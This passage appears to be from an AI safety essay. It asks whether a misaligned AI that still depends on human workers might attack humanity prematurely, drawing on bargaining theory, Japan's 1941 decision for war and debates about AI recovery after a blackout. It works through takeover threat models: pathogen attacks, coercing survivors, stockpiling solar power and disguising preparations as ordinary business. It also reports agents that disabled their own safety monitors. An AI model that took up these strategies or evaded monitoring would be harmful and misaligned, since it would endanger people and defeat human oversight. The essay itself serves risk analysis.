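If the first attack fails, it may be a *warning shot* that alerts people to the danger before a more capable AI tries. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that early work on AI safety often assumed there would be no such warning, and that this assumption now looks weaker. Titotal considers warning shots highly likely if many AIs are misaligned. An attack wouldn't need to be a global catastrophe to serve as a warning. The attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, killed about 3,000 people and changed air travel for decades. Titotal expects several failed AI attacks to produce enough public support for drastic safety measures, perhaps including a ban.

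Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares are much less hopeful. They answer "Maybe" to the question in the title of *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. A clumsy attempt would have to come from a weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. A company could say that the AI failed because it was too stupid, and that the solution was to build a smarter one. They also point out that governments did not ban the riskiest virus research after COVID-19, although some experts suspected that a laboratory leak had caused the pandemic.

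*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists the conditions an event must meet to change policy. People must notice it, be surprised by it and blame AI for it, and it must happen early and suddenly enough to provoke a response. They must also turn against AI development instead of asking for more AI to defend them, and somebody must have a workable policy ready. The post finds it quite plausible that no event will meet all these conditions, but it bases this on pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks by people, and leaves AIs that act on their own for later research. An attack by an AI might well meet some of the conditions more easily, because there would be no terrorist or foreign government to blame instead. People would still need clear evidence that an AI was responsible, which would be hard to establish if the weapon were a virus.

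Clumsy attacks could even reassure people. The worst forecaster attacks first, and if it fights equally badly, its attempt may look ridiculous. Titotal takes this worry seriously only if there are few misaligned AIs, since a series of ever stronger attacks would surely alarm people. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect people to get used to each small step, so that a slightly better escape attempt is no longer news.

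People caught the misbehaving agents that companies disclosed in 2026, such as the two in CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. This shows very little about takeover, because the agents seem mostly to have been trying to finish tasks people had set them, and a company can't disclose an incident it never noticed. The incidents are more useful as evidence of how people react. KSAT's *AI models' breakout from human control brings a told-you-so moment* (2026) quotes Soares calling one of them a warning shot, while other experts saw ordinary trial and error or a company making its product sound powerful. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee saying that similar incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction better than titotal's, though titotal's prediction is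 about attacks that kill, and nobody had died in these incidents.

Titotal also expects bad forecasters to be bad at conquering the world, so the first attack will fail. That is a reasonable guess if the AI overestimates its chance of defeating people, but not if its only error is about how soon robots could replace the human workers it depends on. An AI with only that error might win if it moved first, and the survivors would not discover its mistake until the power went out, when the warning could no longer help them.

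## How overconfidence can start a war that both sides lose

A war that killed the workers an AI depends on would leave both the AI and people worse off than almost any deal. Political scientists have long asked why countries fight wars that both sides lose. Their main answers concern what each side believes about its own strength and likely losses, and whether it trusts the other side's promises.

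### The bargaining theory of war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose two people can split $100 however they like, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Each gets 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 on average from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

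More generally, count everything in dispute as 1. Side A thinks it would win with probability p at a cost of a, and side B thinks it would win with probability q at a cost of b. A will accept no less than p − a, and B no less than q − b, so no settlement can satisfy both if

(p − a) + (q − b) > 1.

When the two sides agree about the odds, p and q add up to 1, so a deal is possible if war would do any damage to either side, however small.

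Fearon finds two convincing explanations of why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway. Each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Or both sides may prefer some deal to war but not trust each other to keep it. Fearon also assumes that neither side would rather gamble for everything than accept a fair share, but a very ambitious AI might prefer the gamble.

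### An AI that overlooks its need for people

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war against people, and people think they have a 60% chance. People expect the war to do them 0.2 in harm. The harm to the AI would actually be 0.6, mostly because it would lose the human labor that keeps it running.

| Cost the AI expects | Least the AI will accept | Least people will accept | Sum | Result |
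|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.05 | war |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | one possible settlement |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | many possible settlements |

In the last row, the two sides still disagree about who would win, but both would prefer any deal that gave the AI between 0.1 and 0.6 to a war. A war would destroy 0.8 of what they were fighting over, whoever won.

These costs can represent an AI's beliefs about maintenance. If victory is worth nothing to an AI that breaks down afterward, an AI with a 70% chance of winning expects a cost of 0.05 when it thinks it has a 93% chance of outlasting its workers, and a cost of 0.6 when it thinks that chance is 14%.

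In this example, the AI could underestimate its dependence on people and still keep the peace. It could settle if it recognized even a sixth of what it would actually lose in a war, and would have to fight only if it almost completely overlooked its need for people.

### Why a warning might not convince it

People could tell the AI that it needs them, but it might not believe them. In Fearon's model, an announcement has no effect if the government loses nothing by making it, because the government would say whatever got it the best deal, true or not. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. German leaders had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and took little notice.

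People would have a strong reason to tell an AI that it couldn't survive without them, even if it could. If engineers left a data center and its power supply unattended for a month, the resulting failures would be more convincing than a warning because they would be much harder to fake. The AI might also bluff by claiming that its robots could replace its human workers. People who had heard such bluffs before might then ignore an AI that sincerely believed the claim.

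Fearon's theory covers mistakes an AI makes because it lacks information, such as when technicians know which pumps are about to fail and the AI doesn't. It doesn't cover an AI that has the full maintenance records but reasons badly and concludes that it can do without technicians. Fearon treats that kind of error as a limit on rationality and sets it aside.

### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

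In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to AIs that have roughly human-level power, have goals that conflict with people's, and can reason strategically. He assumes that both sides act rationally and still finds a significant risk of war, mainly because they might disagree about their chances of winning, the balance of power could shift, and a war would be difficult to keep limited.

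The odds in a war between humans and an AI would be unusually hard to judge. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations, and nobody has ever fought such a war. Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about the odds rather than be equally unsure, because AIs and people may analyze the same evidence differently and both have reason to bluff. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent, and in effect put humanity's chance of victory at 100%.

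That kind of human overconfidence would make an AI's mistakes much more dangerous. If people in the example were certain of winning, they would accept no less than 0.8. A settlement would then be possible only if the AI put the damage it would suffer from war at 0.5 or more. An AI that underestimated its dependence by only a quarter would go to war.

Goldstein also expects AIs to keep getting stronger through more data and computing power, sudden new abilities, and self-improvement. People could not be sure that a stronger AI would keep a promise it made when it was weak, so they might attack first. An AI that expected this might attack even earlier. Some deals would also shift the balance of power. For example, an AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation.

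An AI's dependence on people could make its promises more credible for a while. An AI that will need its workers next year has a good reason not to harm them. But this reason weakens as robots take over the workers' jobs, and people who expected this might want to act while they still had some leverage.

Once a war began, it might be hard to limit. Countries at war sometimes observe an obvious limit, such as not crossing a river or not using poison gas, when both sides gain from it. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no civilians or cities of their own to protect, and that their data centers may be in human cities. One of his suggestions is to give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a conflict could focus on its borders.

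Goldstein doesn't consider the human labor that AIs need. He notes that biological weapons may have no effect on AI systems, but they could harm the technicians who maintain the chips. An AI that overlooked those technicians might think that a pathogen would harm only its enemies. If both sides understood this dependence, sparing power plants and their workers would be an obvious limit to respect, because both sides would lose if these were attacked.

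### Japan and American oil

In December 1941, Japan attacked the United States, which had supplied most of its oil until that summer. Japan's leaders knew about this dependence in detail, so the case shows that a government can understand such a danger and still go to war.

In July, Japanese troops moved into the south of French Indochina, within reach of the oil fields in the Dutch East Indies. The United States froze Japanese assets and began requiring licenses for oil exports. *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941* (Moriyama) explains that Japan could get licenses but had no way to pay, so the oil stopped. Japan lost 80 percent of its supply, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009). The embargo came as a "complete surprise" to the government and the high command, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*,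 a postwar account of Japan's planning.

The Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) calculated how soon military operations would require new supplies. Stocks not already held by the armed forces would last about two and a half months for ordinary gasoline, six weeks for heavy oil and ten days for light oil. The board also warned that Japan would lose ships faster than it could build them unless it immediately won control of the sea and air bases in the south.

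In early September, the board's president gave a longer forecast to a conference attended by the emperor. Suzuki (1941), in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*, said that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942, even with strict limits on civilian use. If Japan secured the south within three or four months, some oil would arrive after about six months, and the region's resources would be fully usable after two years. A war that began in early December would therefore bring the first oil in about June, just as the stocks ran out, which left almost no margin for delay. An AI would likewise need to become self-sufficient before its unattended operating time ran out.

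Japan's leaders also thought they were running out of time to attack. The Liaison Conference's *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941) records that in late October, ministers and military chiefs considered waiting until March, which looked better for diplomatic reasons. But about 4,000 additional soldiers were arriving in the Philippines and Malaya each month, and the military thought a delay would make an attack impossible. The conference decided the war had to begin by early December. Its members were confident about the first battles but saw no military way to force the United States to submit. They also asked for an estimate of shipping losses over three years, but the surviving record doesn't show whether the high command completed one in time.

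Several studies and officers had warned against such a war. *Planning for War* (2020) mentions study groups under army officers Jiro Akimaru and Hideo Iwakuro that examined how far Japan's economy lagged behind those of its potential enemies. In the late 1930s, the American economy was almost five times the size of Japan's. According to Friar Musings' history blog post *From Dialogue to War*, the government's Total War Research Institute saw no chance of winning, but it had no formal role in advising the government. As Record recounts, Admiral Yamamoto, whose fleet would attack Pearl Harbor, predicted in 1940 that "Tokyo will be burnt to the ground three times."

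Japan captured the oil fields within months but could not keep shipping the oil home. It began the war with about 6 million tons of merchant ships and lost more than 8 million, including ships it later built or captured. By 1945, almost no oil was arriving, and American bombers had burned much of Tokyo.

### What kind of mistake Japan made

Overconfidence explains only part of Japan's decision. *Planning for War* argues that the army's staff officers knew Japan could not win. Record blames pride and the threat of economic ruin, because the United States demanded that Japan leave China and Indochina before trade could resume. According to JACAR, Japan's online archive of historical records, the prime minister and foreign minister raised the possibility of withdrawing from China at a meeting on October 12, but the army minister, Hideki Tojo, strongly opposed it. Seen this way, Japan resembles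 an AI that attacks because it expects waiting to be even worse.

Japan's leaders understood how much oil they needed far better than how long the United States would fight. According to Record, they thought Americans were soft and divided, and hoped that bloody island-to-island fighting would exhaust the American will to continue. NDU Press (2022) traces some of their confidence to Japan's naval victory over Russia at Tsushima in 1905.

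Before the attack, American officials made a mistake that bears on the argument from suicide. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, said that no rational Japanese could expect "anything but disaster for his country," as Record quotes him. Acheson was right about the disaster but wrong to think that the prospect of it would deter Japan. The embargo also gave Japan's leaders a deadline. Threatening to cut off an AI's power or repairs might make it more dependent on people's goodwill, but might also convince it that it had to act at once.

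Distrust also made a settlement harder. In August, the Japanese prime minister proposed a meeting with President Roosevelt. American codebreakers had just decrypted a month-old Japanese policy document about expansion to the south. Moriyama describes the original policy as vague and noncommittal, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, took the document as proof that the invitation was a trick. People who read an AI's private reasoning could similarly mistake a plan it had only considered for one it had adopted.

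### Where overconfidence comes from

The political scientist Dominic Johnson argues in *Overconfidence and War* (2004) that mentally healthy people tend to overrate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects, and that this contributes to wars. In a war-game experiment that Johnson and colleagues published in 2006, volunteers overestimated how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack.

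In 2011, Johnson and James Fowler used a mathematical model to explain how such a bias could evolve. Individuals who overrate themselves claim resources that more cautious rivals leave alone. They also get into some fights they lose, but overconfidence still spreads if the resources are valuable enough compared with the damage from fighting.

Training could favor overconfidence in AI systems for a similar reason. If a model is rewarded for completing a difficult coding task and loses little by failing, it has no strong incentive to learn when to decline. This is a plausible explanation for why models overrate their programming ability, but nobody has shown that it is correct. Attempting every task works well when failure does little harm, but it could be disastrous in a war where the AI lost its workforce.

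### Where the comparison with Japan fails

Some of the pressures that led Japan to war with the United States may not affect an AI. Very few Japanese leaders wanted war, but nobody was willing to step in and stop it, according to Kingston's *A High-Stakes Gamble*, a review of a book by the historian Eri Hotta. A single AI would not have to worry about looking weak in front of colleagues. Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, explains Japan's choice with prospect theory, according to which people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. An AI might not share this tendency, although it could have learned it from human writing.

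An AI could also calculate better than Japan's leaders did. Moriyama describes how Japanese officials filled policy documents with contradictory sentences so that nobody would object, and the cabinet could not decide anything if one minister disagreed. An AI could account for its fuel, robots and spare parts in one consistent plan, and act on a pessimistic study instead of filing it away. This advantage would shrink if many AIs with different goals had to agree on the plan.

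But Japan's planners had much better evidence than an AI would have. They had fought modern wars, and they knew from experience how much oil their ships and factories used. Past wars can mislead, as Tsushima did, but an AI would have no such experience to check its estimates against, because no AI has fought a war against humanity or run an economy without people.

Japan could also surrender when it saw that it had lost, and it still had a population that could rebuild the country. An AI that had killed its workers could not get them back by surrendering.

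## What would follow a premature attempt

An AI that attacked too early could not undo the attack when its power supply began to fail. The outcome would depend on whether people had stopped it in time, whether it still had some power, chips and robots that could run without people, and how many people were left to rebuild.

### Four outcomes

| Outcome | People stop the attack in time | The AI keeps a foothold | Enough people survive to rebuild |
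|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt fails early | yes | no | yes |
| People survive heavy losses and the AI shuts down | no | no | yes |
| Both collapse | no | no | no |
| The AI recovers from its mistake | no | yes | yes or no |

An attempt is most likely to fail early if the AI needs people's help. If it has to order equipment, hire assistants or keep running in a company's data center, people have many chances to notice and cut it off. Some people might die, but the attack could still alert others to the danger.

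If the attack succeeds at first, the AI may lose most of its electricity within a day or so. The blackout would also leave survivors without running water or refrigeration, but people, unlike an AI, can live without electricity. In Scientific American, Vermeer writes that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Rebuilding hospitals and power grids would take far longer. The AI's files would still be on its disks, so survivors who didn't know what had attacked them might one day restore power to a data center and start the AI again.

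For both sides to collapse, the harm has to continue after the AI has stopped. A pathogen spreads without electricity, and the greenhouse gases in RAND's climate scenario stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. But Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI could reach the last survivors only if it kept working after society began to collapse. An AI that shut down early would therefore probably leave some people alive, though perhaps too few or too scattered to restore an industrial society.

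In three of the four outcomes, people suffer a catastrophe, and in two of those the AI also shuts down. In the earlier example of an AI with a 60% chance of defeating people but only a 3% chance of lasting success, people face a catastrophe at least 60% of the time. The AI's dependence on people protects them only if the AI knows about it and holds back.

A fairly weak system might be enough to harm both people and itself. One reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* asks how much harm the weakest system could plausibly do, and looks for systems capable enough to hurt people but not to avoid hurting themselves. The reader expects that such systems might arrive sooner than those in other disaster scenarios. One of the reader's examples is a lasting internet outage, which would make it hard to pay for things or stay informed and would disrupt many supply chains. Most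 AI models would also lose contact with the people and machines they work with.

### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

People disagree most about whether an AI could recover. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that with very little preparation, AIs could wipe out humanity and work their way back to running the world. His argument is about a new kind of AI that he expects to learn more like a human brain and to need only about one gaming GPU to think as well and as fast as a person. Existing chips could then run hundreds of millions of such AIs. He also expects each one to learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, as people can. He doesn't expect today's language models to become that capable.

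A commenter challenged this in the discussion. The commenter accepted that an AI might take over in the long run, but argued that killing people would be easy compared with automating enough of the economy to no longer need them. Robots, solar panels and chips depend on long supply chains, and the commenter expected them to stop working within weeks or months if those chains broke. AIs that hadn't automated the economy first might then need at least 300 to 3,000 years to restart robot production, because they would have little computing power and the most accessible raw materials would be gone.

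Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and remotely operates two robots. The robots can build more robots from scrap, and whenever they salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself.

Byrnes asked what would break within weeks or months. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and GPUs reportedly last for decades, especially if the AI keeps them clean and cool. Many homes have decent GPUs, and data centers have many more. If one robot breaks, another can repair it. Simple robots can already do a lot. For $20,000, students have built remotely operated ones that have no fingers but can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.

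The commenter replied that power plants would break down and leave the AI without electricity within two weeks. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel for that reason. He granted that home solar systems often switch themselves off when the grid fails, but he thought a resourceful engineer could get around this with car batteries and wires, so the AI could too. The commenter then admitted missing that the AI didn't need the grid, and agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

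This concession is more limited than it seems, because the objection still holds for the kind of AI the commenter had in mind, one that depends on large data centers and the public grid. The commenter had also said that the first dangerous AIs would probably need more computing power than Byrnes assumes, and pointing to a solar panel doesn't address that claim.

### How much computing power a robot needs

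A gaming GPU draws roughly 300 watts. A typical solar panel produces about 400 watts in full sun but perhaps 60 on average, counting nights and clouds, so one GPU running continuously needs about five panels and some batteries. The table shows what happens if an AI needs more GPUs to operate each robot.

| GPUs per robot | Average power | Solar panels per robot | Robots that 100 million GPUs could operate |
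|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 kW | 5 | 100 million |
| 100 | 30 kW | 500 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 3,000 kW | 50,000 | 10,000 |

In a related discussion, one commenter thought that the chips in a self-driving car would be about enough for a robot. Another noted that some people seem to think the requirement will always be 10,000 GPUs or more, in which case an AI might run out of usable chips before it could make new ones. With that many GPUs, Byrnes's two robots would need 100,000 solar panels before they could do any work.

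Today's best models are much closer to the commenter's picture than to Byrnes's, because they run on servers with many powerful chips. An AI can use a smaller model to move a robot's arms and save the large one for planning, so the top row may not be far off for simple work. But it would be a mistake to apply Byrnes's argument to a large language model as if it already ran on one gaming GPU.

### Whether the robots could keep each other going

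Two robots that repair each other will eventually both be broken at the same time. Suppose that, on average, each breaks after 200 hours of work and takes 50 hours to repair, as in the earlier robot workforce example. Suppose also that breakdowns are random, the robots work around the clock, spare parts never run out, and each working robot can repair one broken robot at a time.

| Robots at the start | Average time until all are broken at once |
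|---|---|
| 2 | 29 days |
| 4 | 5 months |
| 6 | 2 years |
| 10 | 59 years |

An AI with two robots would have about a month to find or build more, while one with ten could carry on for decades. A difference of only a few robots could therefore determine whether the commenter's "weeks or months" or Byrnes's confidence is right. A real AI would probably start with more than two, since manufacturers shipped tens of thousands of humanoids in 2026, but many might be out of reach or locked in buildings. The robots could also share a weakness, such as a joint that wears out and that none of them can make.

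Another commenter doubted that robots made from scrap could keep building more robots. Each generation might be less reliable and less precise than the one before, and building it would wear out its makers. If each of the first two robots built four more before wearing out, but each new generation built only 80% as many per robot as the last, the seventh generation would have about 300 robots, and their numbers would fall after that. Without the loss of quality, the seventh generation would have more than 32,000.

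If the AI learned from its mistakes and improved the design, its robots would get better with each generation instead. Byrnes expects something like this, because he thinks competent engineers can make impressive mechanical hands from widely available parts. But those engineers can order a new part when one doesn't fit, which would be much harder for the AI.

### How long the AI could live on scrap

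Byrnes grants that the AIs would need a long while to make their own chips, but says they would have "all the time in the world." That is true only if the salvaged chips last long enough. If 100 million GPUs fail at 10% a year, the last one fails after about 175 years. If switching most of them off and storing them carefully cuts the loss to 2% a year, more than 200,000 are left after 300 years. Even if the commenter's lower estimate of 300 years is right, then, the AI might survive, but at 3,000 years it would run out of chips at either rate.

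Byrnes also thinks that a minimal chip industry could be far simpler than the existing one, which people have optimized for cost. The most advanced factories print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. An AI could instead draw them with electron beams, which give finer detail and need much simpler machines but are extremely slow. An AI without competitors might fill square kilometers of warehouses with millions of these machines, which no company would do. It would still need ultrapure water, very pure silicon and a workforce big enough to build and maintain the machines.

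Some commenters expect software to solve the problem. They argue that an AI able to kill everyone would probably be improving its own software very quickly, so it might get several times as much work out of the same chips within weeks or months. One of them guesses that any AI that could kill everyone could also recover afterward. Rapid software improvement is the strongest reason to doubt that a premature attempt would destroy the AI. But software research needs chips to run experiments on, and the AI would have the fewest running just after the grid failed. Better software might also help a robot put less wear on its motors, but it wouldn't make the motors more durable.

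### Stockpiles and an orderly shutdown

A commenter in another discussion argues that AIs that expected the blackout could prepare for it rather than let the grid crash and die with it. They could store energy in advance, or use internet-connected devices to shut the grid down in a controlled way. They could also have their own power supply, like the Amazon data center that connects directly to a nuclear plant. The commenter argues that an AI in such a building would have no reason to care about the rest of the American grid.

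How much a fuel stockpile helps depends on how much of the AI has to keep running. A data center that draws 100 megawatts would burn about 220 million liters of diesel a year, most of a supertanker's cargo. Thirty gaming GPUs would need only about 20,000 liters a year, which fits in one tanker truck. An AI might survive a long blackout if it could run on that few GPUs while it made repairs, but otherwise it would soon run out of fuel.

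An orderly shutdown would protect transformers and generators from damage, save fuel and let most of the chips sit idle. But the AI would then have to restart the grid from a blackout, which was difficult in Spain and Portugal even with experienced people at the power plants. It would do better to leave most of the grid off and supply one small area.

An AI that owned a power plant would still need the plant's operators. Without them, a nuclear plant might stop within about a week. The commenter mentions solar panels and radioisotope generators, which make electricity from the heat of radioactive decay and need almost no attention. Radioisotope generators are rare and produce little power, so the AI would depend mostly on solar.

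A commenter on the other side of that discussion thinks a sensible AI would secure a base for rebuilding before it attacked. At a minimum, it would need something like a data center, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. The commenter expects most takeovers to come later, after hundreds of thousands of such robots are working in factories. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* proposes a similar order, in which the AI takes over a country, builds its robotic infrastructure there, and only then releases biological weapons.

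Unlike a careful AI, one that makes a premature attempt has by definition not prepared enough, but infrastructure that people built for their own reasons might save it. Every solar farm, home battery and automated warehouse that companies install makes it a little easier for a careless AI to find a foothold after the grid fails.

Deliberate preparations might be hard to tell from ordinary business. The reader who criticized the AI Impacts essay for not considering the AI's point of view suggests imagining how a person with as much influence as AIs may soon have, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, could help an AI keep running without people. That person could buy batteries, spare parts and solar panels, which would look like prudent planning for power cuts. Cotra suggests looking for signs of preparation anyway, because an AI that tried to take over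 soon would have to take steps toward self-sufficiency. An AI that wrongly thought it was already self-sufficient would give fewer signs.

### Keeping people at work

An AI could also protect itself from underestimating how long robots will take to replace its workers by keeping some people alive and working. Suppose it expects the robots to take two years, but they take eight. It would break down if it had killed the workers, but if it had kept them, it would only need to keep them for six more years. One reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* expects the cheapest and fastest path to self-sufficiency to include keeping some people around, possibly for several human generations.

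Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* is a fictional story in which an AI called U3 keeps some people alive to work for it until robots can replace them. Before it attacks, U3 builds hidden bases on every major continent and stocks them with batteries, computers, excavators, concrete mixers and manufacturing equipment. It picks criminal groups and cult leaders that it can easily manipulate, and protects them from the pathogens it is about to release. These recruits then set up production lines for radios, cameras and protective suits while U3 watches and listens to everything they do. Anyone who talks of rebellion disappears. Within about seven months, only 3% of humanity is left. U3 is building nuclear power plants by 2029, and by 2031 it has more robots than human workers and no longer needs people.

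Clymer warns that his guesses about such a conflict are probably far off, but his story still shows how much an AI would have to get right for this approach to work. U3 chooses people, such as cult leaders, who are easy to manipulate but unlikely to know how to repair a turbine. If 3% of people survived at random, there would be about 240 million of them, more than the tens of millions that Cotra thinks AI now needs. But they would have the wrong mix of skills. For example, about one of the 37 people who lived in trailers to run New York's grid in 2020 would survive.

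U3 makes up for its recruits' lack of skill with detailed instructions. It had already used this method in its laboratories, where workers wore headsets that filmed everything they saw and followed orders they heard through earbuds. An AI could also learn from the footage how people use their hands. Cotra and Lee discuss a similar arrangement, but Lee doubts that people would put up with it.

An AI that was right about its robots and machines could still misjudge its workers' loyalty and meet resistance it hadn't expected. If it had 10,000 coerced workers and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of committing serious sabotage each year, it should expect about ten incidents annually. Workers who realized that the AI would discard them once its robots were ready would also have a reason to delay the robots, perhaps by doing repairs badly or withholding their best methods. Tacit knowledge is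 especially easy to withhold because the AI can't check it against a manual.

Persuasion would avoid some of these problems. Byrnes thinks an AI could get people to do what it wanted by hiring, bribing, tricking or threatening them. He points out that Stalin became a dictator without superhuman intelligence. The commenter replied that Stalin was patient, already held a powerful office and took over a country that others were running, and that Trotsky and others had handled the logistics. The commenter expects a successful AI takeover to look much like Stalin's. An AI that followed this example would have much less need to estimate how long it could operate without people, because it would keep using their institutions.

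A misaligned AI that attacked while it still depended on human labor would have to know which people it needed, including the farmers, truck drivers and nurses who kept its power engineers and chip makers alive. If it attacked with a pathogen and tried to protect these workers with a vaccine, one that had worked in a small trial might fail among thousands of people. The more deaths the attack caused, the more precisely the AI would have to judge which people it could do without.

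This course could mean far fewer deaths than an attack on everyone, but Clymer's story shows that it might not. It would also let an AI that had overrated its robots survive past the point when it would otherwise have been destroyed. People under its control would have to find another way to stop it while it still needed them.

### What tests could settle

Engineers could test parts of Byrnes's argument on a small scale. They could give an AI a solar-powered server, a few robots and a pile of scrap, lock the building for a year, and count how often somebody had to go in. They could repeat the test with two, four and ten robots to see whether reliability rises as steeply as in the table above. The results would depend on the scrap, since plenty of spare motors would make the robots look better than they were.

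Computing power is easier to measure. With each new model, researchers can update their estimate of how many chips it takes to operate a robot well, which should narrow the disagreement between Byrnes and the commenter. They could also store old GPUs for several years and record how many still work. For robot hands, the obstacle may be money. Cotra asks whether somebody could build a great hand for $100 million or whether nobody knows how, and she would like to see a graph of how robotic hands improve over time.

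Finding out how few machines could rebuild an industry is much harder. In his newsletter, Jack Clark describes a plan for doing this on the moon in "just a few decades." Excavators would deliver lunar soil to processing plants fast enough to keep the other machines supplied. The earliest machines would make gases, water, crude metals, ceramics and solar cells. Later ones would add plastics, rubber and more complex chemicals, and only the sixth generation would make all its electronics locally.

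An AI on Earth would have air, water, roads and enormous amounts of scrap, so it should find the early stages much easier. But the plan leaves full local production of electronics until last, and chips are what an AI can least do without. If robots alone built a working copy of the first stages in a desert, we would learn a good deal about producing metals and solar cells but much less about producing chips. We would not learn how well an AI would cope after a war that had damaged the sites it planned to use.
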